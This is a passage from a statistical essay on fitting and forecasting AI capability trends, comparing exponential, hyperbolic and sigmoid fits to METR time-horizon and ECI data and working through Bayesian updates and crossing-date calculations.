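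This comparison favours the hyperbola whatever the data look like. In raw units, a 20% error on GPT-5's horizon is 27 minutes, while a 20% error on GPT-2's is 0.4 seconds. Once the errors are squared, GPT-5's counts about 17 million times as much. A curve fitted in raw units therefore bends to match the last few models, and the rest barely affect it. Fitting to logarithms gives a 20% error the same weight for every model, so the resulting curve can miss the newest horizons by many minutes.

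The user fitted both curves both ways. All four totals below are squared errors in raw units.

| Fitted to | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| The horizons themselves | 0.107 | 0.209 |
| Their logarithms | 1.29 | 6.9 |

The exponential does better in both rows. The original post compared 0.209 from the top row with 1.29 from the bottom row. Its author agreed that this was a mistake and added a correction.

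The post also contained a sign that a hyperbola didn't suit the data. The fit kept improving as q rose to 40, where a hyperbola is close to an exponential. The author had ruled out values above 3, partly because such exponents are usually around 1 in physics. All three dates have now passed without an infinite horizon.

Half a year later, the same problem of scale made progress seem to be levelling off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found an inflection point at 6 June 2025, already in the past. The mean squared error was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, but the sigmoid was fitted to minimize errors in raw units and METR's line to minimize errors in logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair and present the sigmoid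 as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast.

The sigmoid is easy to check because it must be at half its ceiling on its inflection date. The longest measured horizon was 92 minutes in April 2025, for o3, and 110 minutes in July, for Grok 4. A curve that passes between those two values at a June inflection has a ceiling of roughly three to three and a half hours.

METR measured 4 hours 49 minutes on the same task suite for Opus 4.5, which came out five days after the last model in the fit. That result alone wasn't decisive, because the low end of its interval was 1 hour 49 minutes. Opus 4.6 was stronger evidence, since even the low end of the interval Cotra gave was 5.3 hours. By November 2026, models had reached tasks about a working week long, more than ten times the ceiling.

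Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complex model in which the horizon is the product of two sigmoids, one for basic ability and one for reasoning. It put the inflection point for reasoning at 6 June 2026, followed by a plateau. The longer horizons of late 2026 count against that date too, but the idea behind the model doesn't depend on it. A series of technologies that each level off can produce a nearly exponential trend as long as new ones keep arriving. There would be little warning before such a trend flattened, and no curve fitted to past horizons could rule out the flattening.

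### Four curves through the same data

The user who corrected the hyperbola also tried a double exponential and a sigmoid. Both seemed to fit the past data as well as the exponential did, but the double exponential predicted much faster growth and the sigmoid much slower growth.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested this more thoroughly with the TH1.1 results. Moss estimated the horizons and the trend together from the individual successes and failures, instead of calculating a horizon for each model and then fitting a line. The method assumes that success depends on the difference between an AI's ability and a task's difficulty. A task's expected difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

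Moss then modelled ability over time in four ways: as a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve with a ceiling. All four fitted the data about equally well. The table shows when the first three reach two very long horizons at 50% success. The curve with a ceiling almost never reaches either.

| Path of ability | One-month horizon, mean date | 125-year horizon, mean date | 95% interval for 125 years |
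|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |

Some forecasts use a horizon of 125 years as a threshold for an AI that could automate coding. The straight line and the quadratic reach a one-month horizon ten months apart, and a 125-year horizon 31 months apart. Each curve's interval covers only the uncertainty within that curve, so an analyst who reports only the straight line's interval leaves out the larger uncertainty about the trend's shape.

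Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimated date hardly moved from the range Moss had assumed before looking at the data, so the data contained almost no information about when, or whether, horizons would become infinite.

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the series goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that most of the curved paths probably wouldn't fit the early models well. Kwa guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss repeated the analysis with all the data and again found little difference between the four paths. A kink stood out shortly before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and no single smooth curve fit it well.

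A quadratic can't represent a sudden change of pace followed by steady growth. If the pace jumped in early 2024 and then held steady, a quadratic fitted across the jump will still bend upwards and predict that the pace keeps rising. If the trend is still bending, the pace should also have kept rising after the jump. The doubling time was about 120 days for the four models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, and about 110 days in METR's November 2026 update. That 9% increase in pace was measured on different tasks and is too small to show that the trend is still bending.

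### When the scale itself bends

The trend can also appear to bend because of how human time converts into difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30.

Suppose ability rises at a perfectly steady rate. The horizon is the task length whose difficulty matches that ability, so

pace of the horizon = pace of ability / steepness of the conversion

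If models improve at a constant rate, and difficulty normally rises with task length fast enough to give a doubling time of 120 days, then the doubling time will be 40 days over a range of lengths where difficulty rises only a third as fast. The trend will bend upwards when models enter that range and back down when they leave it.

METR's published horizons contain less of this distortion than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian compared them with the models' estimated abilities and found an almost perfectly linear relationship, with an R² of 0.996. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time and estimates each horizon from tasks of every length, so a short flat stretch has little effect on the result. METR's chart is close to a chart of ability with the axis labelled in hours, so any bend in it so far more likely reflects a change in ability than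 a quirk of the 2-to-30-minute range.

Nguyen and Fithian point out that the same conversion from task length to difficulty isn't guaranteed to hold beyond the current range, which ends at about 30 hours. They note that difficulty could rise unusually slowly or steeply with length there. The longer tasks in the update by Kinniment and colleagues therefore make a bend at the end of the trend harder to interpret. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, which ErnestScribbler could not rule out, errors in the human times could also hide a real bend.

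Nguyen and Fithian's diagnostic plots can separate a change in ability from a change in how ability converts to a time horizon. For each task length, such as one hour or four hours, an analyst plots each model's log-odds of success against its release date. If ability is accelerating, the curves for all the well-measured lengths steepen at the same time. If only the conversion has changed, the horizon jumps while those curves keep their old slope.

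### Scoring curves against each other

A curve with an extra parameter can never fit past data worse than a straight line if the line is a special case of it. A fair comparison therefore has to charge for the extra flexibility. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, does this by adding a penalty for each parameter. For least squares, the version for small samples is

AICc = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

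RSS is the sum of the squared residuals, n is the number of models, and k is the number of quantities estimated, including the amount of scatter. The curve with the lowest value is preferred.

With 12 models, the penalty is 9.0 for a straight line and 13.7 for a quadratic or a three-parameter hyperbola, so a bent curve must reduce the squared residuals by about a third to match the straight line's score. Five models are too few for this test, because the last term of the criterion for a bent curve then has a denominator of zero and the criterion can't be calculated.

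*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* applied this criterion to METR's 50% horizons, leaving out GPT-2 and GPT-3. It converted the scores into Akaike weights, which are shares that add up to 1. The exponential got 0.55 and the hyperbola 0.45, so the exponential was only slightly ahead. According to the post, the weights change considerably depending on which models are included.

Other criteria penalize flexibility differently. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the 2k penalty with k·ln n, which is stricter when n, the number of data points, is at least eight. Minimum description length also accounts for how many different patterns a formula could fit, so two curves with the same number of parameters can get different penalties.

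These differences determine which curve is selected when two are nearly identical. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes two almost indistinguishable curves fitted in research on how people value delayed rewards. AIC, BIC and cross-validation all selected one, while minimum description length selected the other. If the selected shape of METR's trend also depends on the criterion, the data aren't yet enough to tell whether the trend has bent upwards.

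#### Predicting results left out of the fit

In cross-validation, which replaces the penalty, the analyst leaves out some data, fits the curve to the rest, and checks how well it predicts the omitted data. Moss used a leave-one-out score, which is the sum of the log probabilities a curve gives to each observation when that observation is left out of the fit. The four paths' scores differed by at most about 6 points on TH1.1 and about 3 on the full data.

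Leaving out scattered observations is a weak test of a forecast. If the analyst omits one of Opus 4.5's task results, they can still estimate its capability from its other results, and the models before and after it constrain the curve. A straight line and a quadratic will then give nearly the same prediction for the omitted result. Their predictions diverge for models beyond the end of the series, so the more relevant test is to hold out the latest models and predict their results from the earlier ones.

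In the short TH1.1 series, a straight line fitted to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5 predicts 504 minutes for Opus 4.5. A quadratic, which passes exactly through all three points, predicts 103 minutes. METR measured 320 minutes, which is 0.7 doublings below the straight line's prediction and 1.6 above the quadratic's.

With Opus 4.5 in the fit, the quadratic reduces the squared residuals by three quarters compared with the straight line. But it predicts 298 minutes for Opus 4.6, less than Opus 4.5 had already achieved, while the straight line predicts 543. The official figure is 719 and the better-supported estimate is about 500, so the straight line's prediction is closer either way. Both times, the curve that fit the past results better was worse at predicting the next model.

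Curves fitted by early 2026 allow a longer test. The table compares their predictions for late November with a horizon of about 40 hours. The comparison is approximate because METR had changed the tasks by then.

| Curve | Prediction for late November 2026 | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, models since 2019 | 19 hours | −1.1 |
| Straight line, models since 2023 | 37 hours | −0.1 |
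| Straight line, models since 2024 | 93 hours | +1.2 |
| Sigmoid with a June 2025 inflection | under 4 hours | below −3.3 |
| Hyperbola with q = 1, 2 or 3 | already infinite | infinite |

The strongly curved candidates did far worse than any of the straight lines. This doesn't rule out a gentle bend, since a mild quadratic would also have predicted a horizon near 40 hours. But a straight line starting in 2023 is enough to explain where horizons stood in November 2026.

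### How much one surprising model counts

A single high score is weak evidence for an upward bend if a straight trend explains it almost as well. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is by dividing the probability of the score under the bent trend by its probability under the straight one.

Suppose a new model is 0.9 doublings above the straight line and 0.4 above the bent curve. Scores scatter around the true trend with a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings, which is what 0.5 of measurement error and 0.5 of real variation between releases add up to. With normal errors, the ratio is

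e^((0.9² − 0.4²)/(2 × 0.7²)) = e^0.66 = 1.9

The score favours the bend by a likelihood ratio of only about 2 to 1. Someone who gave the bend a 25% chance beforehand should now give it about 39%. Even if the bent curve had predicted the score exactly, the ratio would be just 2.3. If the measurement error were as large as Opus 4.6's (0.93 doublings), the original ratio would fall to 1.3.

The analyst must also fix both curves before looking at the new score. A quadratic refitted to include that score will pass close to it almost regardless of its value, so a ratio calculated from the refitted curve would count the curve's flexibility as a successful prediction.

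#### The argument over GPT-5

A disappointing score deserves the same caution. In August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* saw GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*. The commenter pointed out that the curve showed four hours by the end of the year, which would have required a model with almost ten times GPT-5's horizon within five months. GPT-5 had also scored below the forecast on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs.

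Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed that progress looked slower than the forecast but said that the published curve was a simplified version of the underlying model. That model produced many possible paths, and GPT-5's result wasn't strong evidence against the central one, which reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. The forecast had also given some probability to plain exponential growth. Another commenter noted that the measurement was uncertain, with a 95% interval of 8 to 65 minutes at 80% success, which is a standard deviation of 0.77 doublings.

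For a rough estimate of how strong the evidence was, suppose the superexponential curve started from the 20 minutes that METR had measured for o3 in April 2025. A curve that reached four hours by the end of December would have been at 59 minutes or less when GPT-5 came out, because its growth speeds up over time. A straight line with a doubling time of 207 days would have been at 29 minutes. GPT-5's 25 minutes was up to 1.24 doublings below the curve and 0.22 below the line. The likelihood ratio is at most 3.5 to 1 in favour of the straight line, and about 2.4 to 1 after allowing for real variation between releases.

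So GPT-5 was moderate evidence against that curve and weaker evidence against superexponential growth in general, since a gentler bend would have predicted a lower score. METR later raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by more than half when it changed the test suite. The published curve still turned out to be too steep, as Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of little more than an hour.

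One commenter in the same discussion predicted the opposite, that growth would turn into a sigmoid and models would fall behind even the slower exponential before they reached tasks of 8 to 16 hours. In the autumn of 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 113 minutes, which was shorter than GPT-5's, seemed to support this. A few months later, Opus 4.6 reached the 8-to-16-hour range ahead of the slower trend.

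Waiting makes the test much more powerful, because the gap between a straight line and a bent curve grows faster over time. If the pace rises by one doubling a year every year, the bent curve is only 0.1 doublings above the straight line after six months, 0.5 after one year and 2 after two years. If models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings, a result exactly on the bent curve is 1.3 times as likely under the bend as under the straight line after one year, and about 60 times as likely after two.

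## Updating the trend's parameters by Bayesian methods

To update a trend by Bayesian methods, the analyst starts with a probability distribution over the line's level and slope, called the prior, and uses it to predict a new model's score. Once the actual score is known, the analyst shifts the distribution in proportion to the gap between that score and the prediction. The shift is larger if the slope was uncertain beforehand and smaller if the measurement is poor. The updated distribution, called the posterior, becomes the prior for the next model.

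### The weight on a new point

METR's doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 can serve as a prior. It equals a slope of 2.79 doublings a year, and its interval of 107 to 161 days gives a standard deviation of 0.29. Moss's reanalysis in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives almost the same prior. Its estimated doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1, gives the same slope with a standard deviation of 0.23. Moss considered this interval too narrow because the analysis treated human times as exact, so 0.29 is the safer choice.

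Suppose the level of the line at the centre of the data has a standard deviation of 0.15 doublings, and the new model comes out 1.5 years after that centre. METR measures it about as precisely as Claude Opus 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.54, and real differences between releases add a scatter of 0.4. The change in slope for each doubling of surprise is then

K = xσ_b² / (σ_a² + x²σ_b² + s² + τ²)

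Here, x is the time from the centre of the data to the new model, σ_b and σ_a are the prior standard deviations of the slope and level, s is the measurement error, and τ is the scatter between models. Engineers call K the Kalman gain, after Rudolf Kalman, who published the method in 1960.

The bottom of the fraction is the total variance of the surprise, from all four sources. The top is the covariance between the slope and the new score. If the true slope is higher than expected, the score will tend to be higher too, and this effect grows with x. In the example,

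K = (1.5 × 0.0841) / (0.0225 + 0.1892 + 0.2916 + 0.1600) = 0.19

A surprise of 0.9 doublings, meaning a horizon almost twice as long as predicted, therefore raises the slope by 0.9 × 0.19, or 0.17 doublings a year. This shortens the doubling time from 131 days to 123. The slope's variance shrinks by K × xσ_b², leaving a standard deviation of 0.25 doublings a year and a 95% range of 106 to 147 days for the doubling time.

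The new result was 0.9 doublings above the prediction, but it raises the trend line at the new model's date by only 0.29. The best guess is that about 0.40 of the gap came from measurement error and 0.22 from the model being unusually good for its date. A gap this large is also unremarkable. The gap's standard deviation is the square root of 0.663, or 0.81, so a gap of at least 0.9 in either direction would occur about 27% of the time even if the prior was right.

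Changing only the measurement error gives these results for the same score:

| Standard deviation of the measurement | Gain (K) | Change in slope | Doubling time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 doublings | 0.28 | +0.26 | 120 days | 105 to 140 |
| 0.54 doublings | 0.19 | +0.17 | 123 days | 106 to 147 |
| 1.08 doublings | 0.08 | +0.07 | 127 days | 107 to 157 |

Halving the measurement error raises the gain by only half, because the scatter between models remains. Doubling the error cuts the gain by more than half. The last row is close to the case of Opus 4.6, whose horizon measurement had a standard deviation of 0.93. A horizon measured that imprecisely should hardly move the slope, even when it is almost twice the prediction.

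The measurement error also has to include mistakes that the bootstrap doesn't capture. For example, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a regularization mistake with an effect of up to 0.32 doublings. Adding an independent error of that size increases the standard deviation from 0.54 to 0.63 doublings and the updated doubling time from 123 to 124 days.

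### When the answer is the same as a refit

Bayesian updating gives exactly the same line as least squares if it uses the same error model and a flat prior, which treats every level and slope as equally plausible before any data. The result is the same whether the analyst processes the models one at a time or all at once.

In the series from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, a flat prior updated on the first four models becomes a distribution centred on their least-squares line. If every score has the same error variance, that variance cancels out of the formula for K, and Opus 4.6 changes the slope by 0.77 doublings a year for each doubling of surprise, the same change that an ordinary refit gives. The line at Opus 4.6's own date moves by 0.58 of the surprise, which is the model's leverage. If the error variances differ between models, the update matches weighted least squares instead.

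Any extra caution in a Bayesian analysis comes from information that an ordinary refit leaves out, namely what the analyst knew before the series began, how imprecise each measurement is and how much the slope may change over time.

Estimating the error from only a few models can undo the benefit of Bayesian updating. Smart (2023), in *Using Bayes Theorem to Develop CERs*, discusses the same problem in cost estimation, where analysts often have a large old data set and a small new one. Bayesian regression averages the coefficients from the two sets, giving more weight to the less uncertain ones. But a few points usually lie closer to their own fitted line than the wider population does, so an analyst who treats the small set's scatter as the true error gives that set too much weight.

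METR's recent series has this problem. The four models before Opus 4.6 scatter around their trend line with a standard deviation of 0.34 doublings, which is less than the measurement error for most of them. Using 0.34 as the total error in the worked example would double the gain to 0.39 and shorten the doubling time to 116 days.

### Other ways to respond to the same surprise

The basic update assumes normal errors and one constant slope. Relaxing either assumption changes how the estimated trend responds to the same score.

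#### Heavy-tailed errors

A normal distribution gives very large errors almost no probability, so a score far from the prediction has to move the trend line. A Student-t distribution has heavier tails, giving large errors more probability. With four degrees of freedom and the same scale as before, the slope moves by 0.16 after a surprise of 0.9 doublings, almost the same as with normal errors. After a surprise of three doublings, or a horizon eight times the prediction, the slope moves by only 0.19, compared with 0.57 with normal errors. A surprise that large is more likely to come from a faulty measurement than from an ordinary error.

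Unlike Huber regression, Bayesian updating works even for the newest model, because the analyst makes the prediction before the score arrives and the prior limits how far that score can move the trend line.

#### A slope that drifts

The analyst can also let the slope drift a little at random over time. Suppose the slope typically changes by 0.3 doublings per year over one year, and the drift begins at the centre of the data. The slope is then less certain when the new model arrives than under the prior alone, so the gain rises from 0.19 to 0.30. The same surprise of 0.9 doublings now shortens the doubling time to 119 days.

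Drift gives models less weight as they age, whereas a fitting window drops them entirely once they pass a cutoff. Drift also widens the 95% range for the current doubling time to 96–159 days. The analyst can choose the amount of drift by checking which value would have best predicted each past model from the ones before it.

#### An abrupt break

A change-point model allows for a sudden change of pace. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best score on its index became 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's horizons became 40% faster in October 2024. Since there has been one clear break in a few years, a 10% chance of another within several months is a reasonable starting point.

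Suppose any break in the trend came nine months before the new model and changed the slope by an amount with a standard deviation of one doubling a year. A full change-point model would average over many possible dates, but one date is enough to illustrate the method. The surprise of 0.9 doublings is about equally probable with and without a break, so the chance of a break stays at 10%. The estimate of the current slope rises by 0.64 doublings a year if there was a break and by 0.17 if there wasn't. The weighted average is a rise of 0.22, which gives a doubling time of 121 days.

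#### Averaging over curves

Bayesian model averaging applies the same approach to the shape of the trend. The analyst multiplies each curve's prior probability by the probability of the new score under that curve, rescales the results to add up to 1, and uses them as weights to average the curves' forecasts.

Suppose the analyst assigns a probability of 75% to a straight line and 25% to a bent curve. The two have the same level and slope at the centre of the data, but by the new model's date the curve is half a doubling above the line and rising at 3.46 doublings a year. The new score is 0.9 doublings above the line and 0.4 above the curve. After allowing for uncertainty about where the line and the curve lie, the likelihood ratio is 1.6 to 1 in favour of the curve, which raises the curve's probability to 35%. The average doubling time falls from 123 days to 115.

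Evidence this weak is easy to overrate. In guidelines reproduced in the textbook chapter *Bayesian framework*, Kass and Raftery describe odds below 3 to 1 as "not worth more than a bare mention". Moss wrote, "Your priors rule here," about choosing between the four curves in the reanalysis of METR's data. The data would barely change the weights in an average over those curves.

The next table adds a much larger surprise, of three doublings.

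| Assumption | Doubling time after a surprise of 0.9 | After a surprise of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant slope, normal errors | 123 days | 109 days |
| Heavy-tailed errors | 124 days | 123 days |
| Drifting slope | 119 days | 99 days |
| 10% chance of a break | 121 days | 83 days |
| Straight and bent curves averaged | 115 days | 97 days |

The choice of assumption makes little difference for the smaller surprise. The last row is lower mainly because the average starts at 123 days instead of 131. For the larger surprise, heavy-tailed errors barely change the trend, while the change-point model raises the chance of a break to 65% and shortens the doubling time by more than a third. Both responses are reasonable, since an extreme score could be a bad measurement or a real change of pace. Under a model with both features, both explanations would remain plausible until more scores arrived.

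### Why a tight prior reacts late

The main objection to a Bayesian update is that a confident prior can hide a real acceleration. An analyst who trusts years of steady growth will attribute each high score to error, and may keep doing this long after growth has sped up.

METR's series contains something close to a test of this. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* notes that the first signs of faster growth in 2024 looked speculative until TH1.1 supported them ten months later. Someone using the long-run doubling time of 207 days as a prior would have had a slope of 1.76 doublings per year, with a standard deviation of 0.17. With everything else as in the worked example, a surprise of 0.9 doublings would have shortened the estimated doubling time only to 199 days.

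The usual way to make a run of surprises count for more is to add drift and break terms to the model. Suppose the true pace rose from 2.79 doublings a year to 3.99, a doubling time of 91 days, nine months before the first new model came out. Three models come out at three-month intervals and score 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 doublings above the old trend line.

| Assumption | After one model | After two | After three |
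|---|---|---|---|
| Constant slope | 123 days | 118 days | 114 days |
| 10% chance of a break | 121 days | 115 days | 110 days |
| Drifting slope | 119 days | 112 days | 108 days |

After three models, the estimate that lets the slope drift has captured half of the real change, compared with about a third for the estimate that holds the slope constant. Allowing more drift, with a typical change of 0.5 over a year, would lower the estimated doubling time to 103 days. The probability of a break rises from 10% to 13% after the second model and 17% after the third. Each score fits a break better than the one before, but the measurements are too imprecise for three scores to establish whether one occurred.

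The reply only partly succeeds. Any method that gives little weight to a single lucky score will also be slow to recognize a real change, and the extra terms reduce this delay without removing it. More precise measurements help with both problems. If responding quickly matters more than avoiding false alarms, the analyst can also allow more drift, as long as they decide this before seeing the new score.

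### The two high scores of November 2026

The ECI provided a real case of one surprise followed by another. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026 and found growth of 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year in the earlier trend for models without reasoning.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It scored a record 174, above the previous high of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The trend gives about 167.9 for that date, so Fable 5.2 was 6.1 points above it, or roughly five months ahead. Bogaart and colleagues noted that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but called the score "just one data point".

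The treatment of error greatly affects how surprising the score was. An ordinary regression on the 13 published scores gives a standard error of 1.4 points for predicting a new score on that date, which puts Fable 5.2 more than four standard errors above the trend. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval runs from about 164.3 to 173.9. The score is at the upper edge of that interval, so a result that high should occur about one time in twenty.

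Epoch AI gets the wider interval by recalculating all the scores in 500 bootstrap samples and refitting the trend in each. It then adds the scatter of models around each line, using a Student-t distribution because 13 models are too few to estimate that scatter precisely. The interval extends further above the trend than below it.

A Bayesian update can use similar uncertainties. Fable 5, the last model in the fit, has a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the scatter between releases is 1 point, and the standard deviations are 0.5 points for the line's level and 1.5 points a year for its slope, the prediction interval is almost as wide as Epoch AI's. With these values, the 6.1-point surprise raises the slope from 14.2 to 16.1 points a year.

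#### What the second score adds

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed within days. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported on 19 November that it matched Fable 5.2 on the ECI, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the two as the index's top models.

A fit restricted to record-setting models would leave out GPT-6.2 Astra if it scored even slightly below 174. That would waste evidence, because a second high score from a different company makes it less likely that Fable 5.2 was an unusually good release. The second score is much weaker evidence against an error in the index, since both scores depend on the index.

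The ECI estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a benchmark counts as harder if capable models can't score highly on it. If the index overrates the difficulty of a benchmark that two new models both do well on, both models' ECI scores will be too high, so their errors are correlated. Two measurements whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth only 2/(1 + ρ) independent ones, or 1.33 when ρ is 0.5.

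If GPT-6.2 Astra is also treated as 6.1 points above the trend on the same date, the results are:

| Correlation between the measurement errors | Trend after both models, points a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16.9 |
| 0.5 | 16.5 |
| 0.8 | 16.3 |
| 1 | 16.2 |

If the measurement errors were independent, the second model would add 0.8 points a year to the 16.1 from Fable 5.2 alone. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would add about half as much. Even if they were identical, it would add a little, because the scatter between releases would still be independent.

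Epoch AI's published probabilities give a rough idea of the correlation between the errors in two models' scores. In November, Epoch AI replaced the index's original statistical method with a Bayesian one. Barry (2026) recommends the new method in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* because its uncertainties are better justified and it allows direct comparisons between models. This changes how Epoch AI scores models and is separate from a Bayesian update of the trend. Under the new method, GPT-6 Astra has a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. If the gap between their scores is 5 points, that probability implies a standard deviation of about 2.1 points for the difference. Independent errors of 2 points each would give 2.8, so the correlation would be about 0.4. It would be about 0.6 if the gap were 4 points and about 0.2 if it were 6.

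The scores aren't final either. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, and it was later listed at 169. That three-point change is half of Fable 5.2's lead over the trend. The trend line also uses scores from 1 September, before the method changed. Bogaart and colleagues report that the new method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, but any such shift could affect both November scores together.

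GPT-6 Astra was also above the trend, which doesn't reach 169 until December. A modest acceleration is therefore more plausible after November than before it, and about 16 or 17 points a year is a reasonable estimate of the trend under these assumptions.

The same caution applies to METR's time horizons, since two high estimates in a row can reflect the same lucky choice of tasks. An analyst who treats their errors as independent will move the slope too far.

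### Choosing a prior and testing it

An earlier trend is the most direct source of a prior, as in the worked example. The analyst must check that the trend doesn't already include the new model. METR's 131-day estimate includes Opus 4.5, for instance, so updating it with Opus 4.5's score would count the same result twice. The analyst should also widen METR's interval to allow for the choice of models and years.

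Other benchmarks can help the analyst decide how much drift to allow and how likely a break is. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared several curves by how well they predicted unseen data and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including the ECI and METR's horizons. Another index can also suggest a prior mean. If the ECI trend has risen from 14.2 to 16.1 points a year and horizons have sped up in proportion, METR's slope would rise from 2.79 to about 3.17 doublings a year, a doubling time of 115 days. But when the same models get their METR scores, the analyst shouldn't treat the ECI and METR results as independent evidence of acceleration.

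Growth in computing power is more useful as a reason to allow for a future slowdown than as a way to set the prior's slope. It drives much of AI progress and doesn't depend on any benchmark, but its relationship to capability trends isn't stable. Bogaart and colleagues report that additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or one doubling every nine months. At METR's pace of 2.79 doublings a year, horizons have doubled about twice for each of those doublings. In 2023, however, additions to capacity grew about sixfold. Their growth later slowed by about half, measured in doublings, while the ECI trend almost doubled its pace. A prior based only on this measure would have implied that the ECI trend would slow down.

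None of these sources determines the prior precisely, so the analyst should repeat the update with several priors. Here is the update for the score in the worked example again, with the prior slope taken from each of four published METR trends in turn. The line's level at the centre of the data and all the standard deviations stay the same.

| Prior doubling time | Surprise, in doublings | Doubling time after the update |
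|---|---|---|
| 196 days (models since 2019) | +2.3 | 159 days |
| 165 days (since 2023, old task suite) | +1.8 | 143 days |
| 131 days (since 2023) | +0.9 | 123 days |
| 89 days (since 2024) | −1.1 | 94 days |

An analyst who expected slow growth would see the same score as a sign of acceleration, while one who expected fast growth would find it disappointing. Updating on the score removes only 29% of the difference between their slopes, so a posterior reported from just one of these priors would mostly reflect that prior.

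The result also depends on the width of the prior. With a prior doubling time of 131 days, halving the slope's prior standard deviation to 0.145 gives an updated doubling time of 128 days, while doubling the standard deviation to 0.58 gives 116 days.

Comparing the widths of the prior and posterior shows how much the new score contributed. In the worked example, the slope's standard deviation falls from 0.29 to 0.25, so most of the uncertainty remains. Moss's posterior for the date when horizons might become infinite hardly differed from the prior. Moss didn't run a prior sensitivity analysis, but expected the choice of prior to matter little because there was so much data. That is reasonable for the average slope over the period METR has measured, but not for a recent change of pace, because only a few models provide evidence about it.

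An analyst can also test a prior on past releases. The analyst sets the prior using only the models available at some earlier date, predicts each later score in turn, subtracts the prediction from the actual score, and divides the difference by its predicted standard deviation. If the prior and error model are sound, the resulting values should average about zero and have a standard deviation near 1. A run of positive values means the prior growth rate is too low or the prior allows too little drift. Values nearly all close to zero mean the assumed errors are too large, so the analyst has been giving new models too little weight.

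## Carrying the update through to a forecast date

A trend becomes a date once the analyst picks a target. The usual one for METR's series is 167 hours, a month of full-time work. If the doubling time stays constant,

crossing date = date of the current level + log₂(target / current level) × doubling time

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to go. Both horizons must refer to the same success rate, because horizons differ widely between rates. GPT-5's first published horizons were 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which are 2.45 doublings apart. At 170 days per doubling, the 80% horizon would reach a month almost 14 months after the 50% horizon.

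The table works out the date for the 50% horizon in three ways.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Doublings to go | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5: 5 h 20 min on 24 November 2025 | 131 days | 4.97 | 6 September 2027 |
| Opus 4.6: 12 h on 5 February 2026 | 131 days | 3.80 | 18 June 2027 |
| Opus 4.6: 12 h on 5 February 2026 | 102 days | 3.80 | 27 February 2027 |

The 131-day figure is the trend METR published in January 2026 for models released since 2023. The 102-day figure is close to what the five-model series gave with Opus 4.6's first published score.

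### Level and slope

Opus 4.6 moves the date in two ways. It raises the current level, and it may also steepen the trend.

The change in level moves the forecast date 80 days earlier. Opus 4.6's horizon was 1.17 doublings longer than Opus 4.5's, which would take 153 days on a trend that doubles every 131 days. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 just 73 days after Opus 4.5, 80 days sooner than the trend implied. This shift is the same for every target horizon.

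The change in slope accounts for 110 days, because each of the 3.8 remaining doublings takes 29 fewer days. Unlike the level effect, this effect grows with the distance to the target. For a target horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, it would be 214 days.

The total is about 190 days in either order, but the split between slope and level depends on which step comes first. If the analyst shortens the doubling time before moving the starting point, the slope accounts for 144 days and the level for 46.

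The 110-day doubling time also overstates the effect of Opus 4.6, because the comparison switches from a fit with many models to one with five. The five-model series already had a doubling time of 120 days before Opus 4.6 was added. In the fit since 2023, METR's February additions shortened the doubling time only to about 123 days, according to *AGI Progress Journal*. Using 123 days would put the third crossing date at 18 May 2027 and reduce the slope effect to about 30 days.

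An error that shifts every horizon by the same number of doublings leaves the slope unchanged but moves the crossing date. At 131 days per doubling, an error of 1.2 doublings, the size ErnestScribbler considered for the human times, would move the date by more than five months. A 10% error in the doubling time itself would move the date in the second row by only 50 days.

### Starting from the line instead of the newest dot

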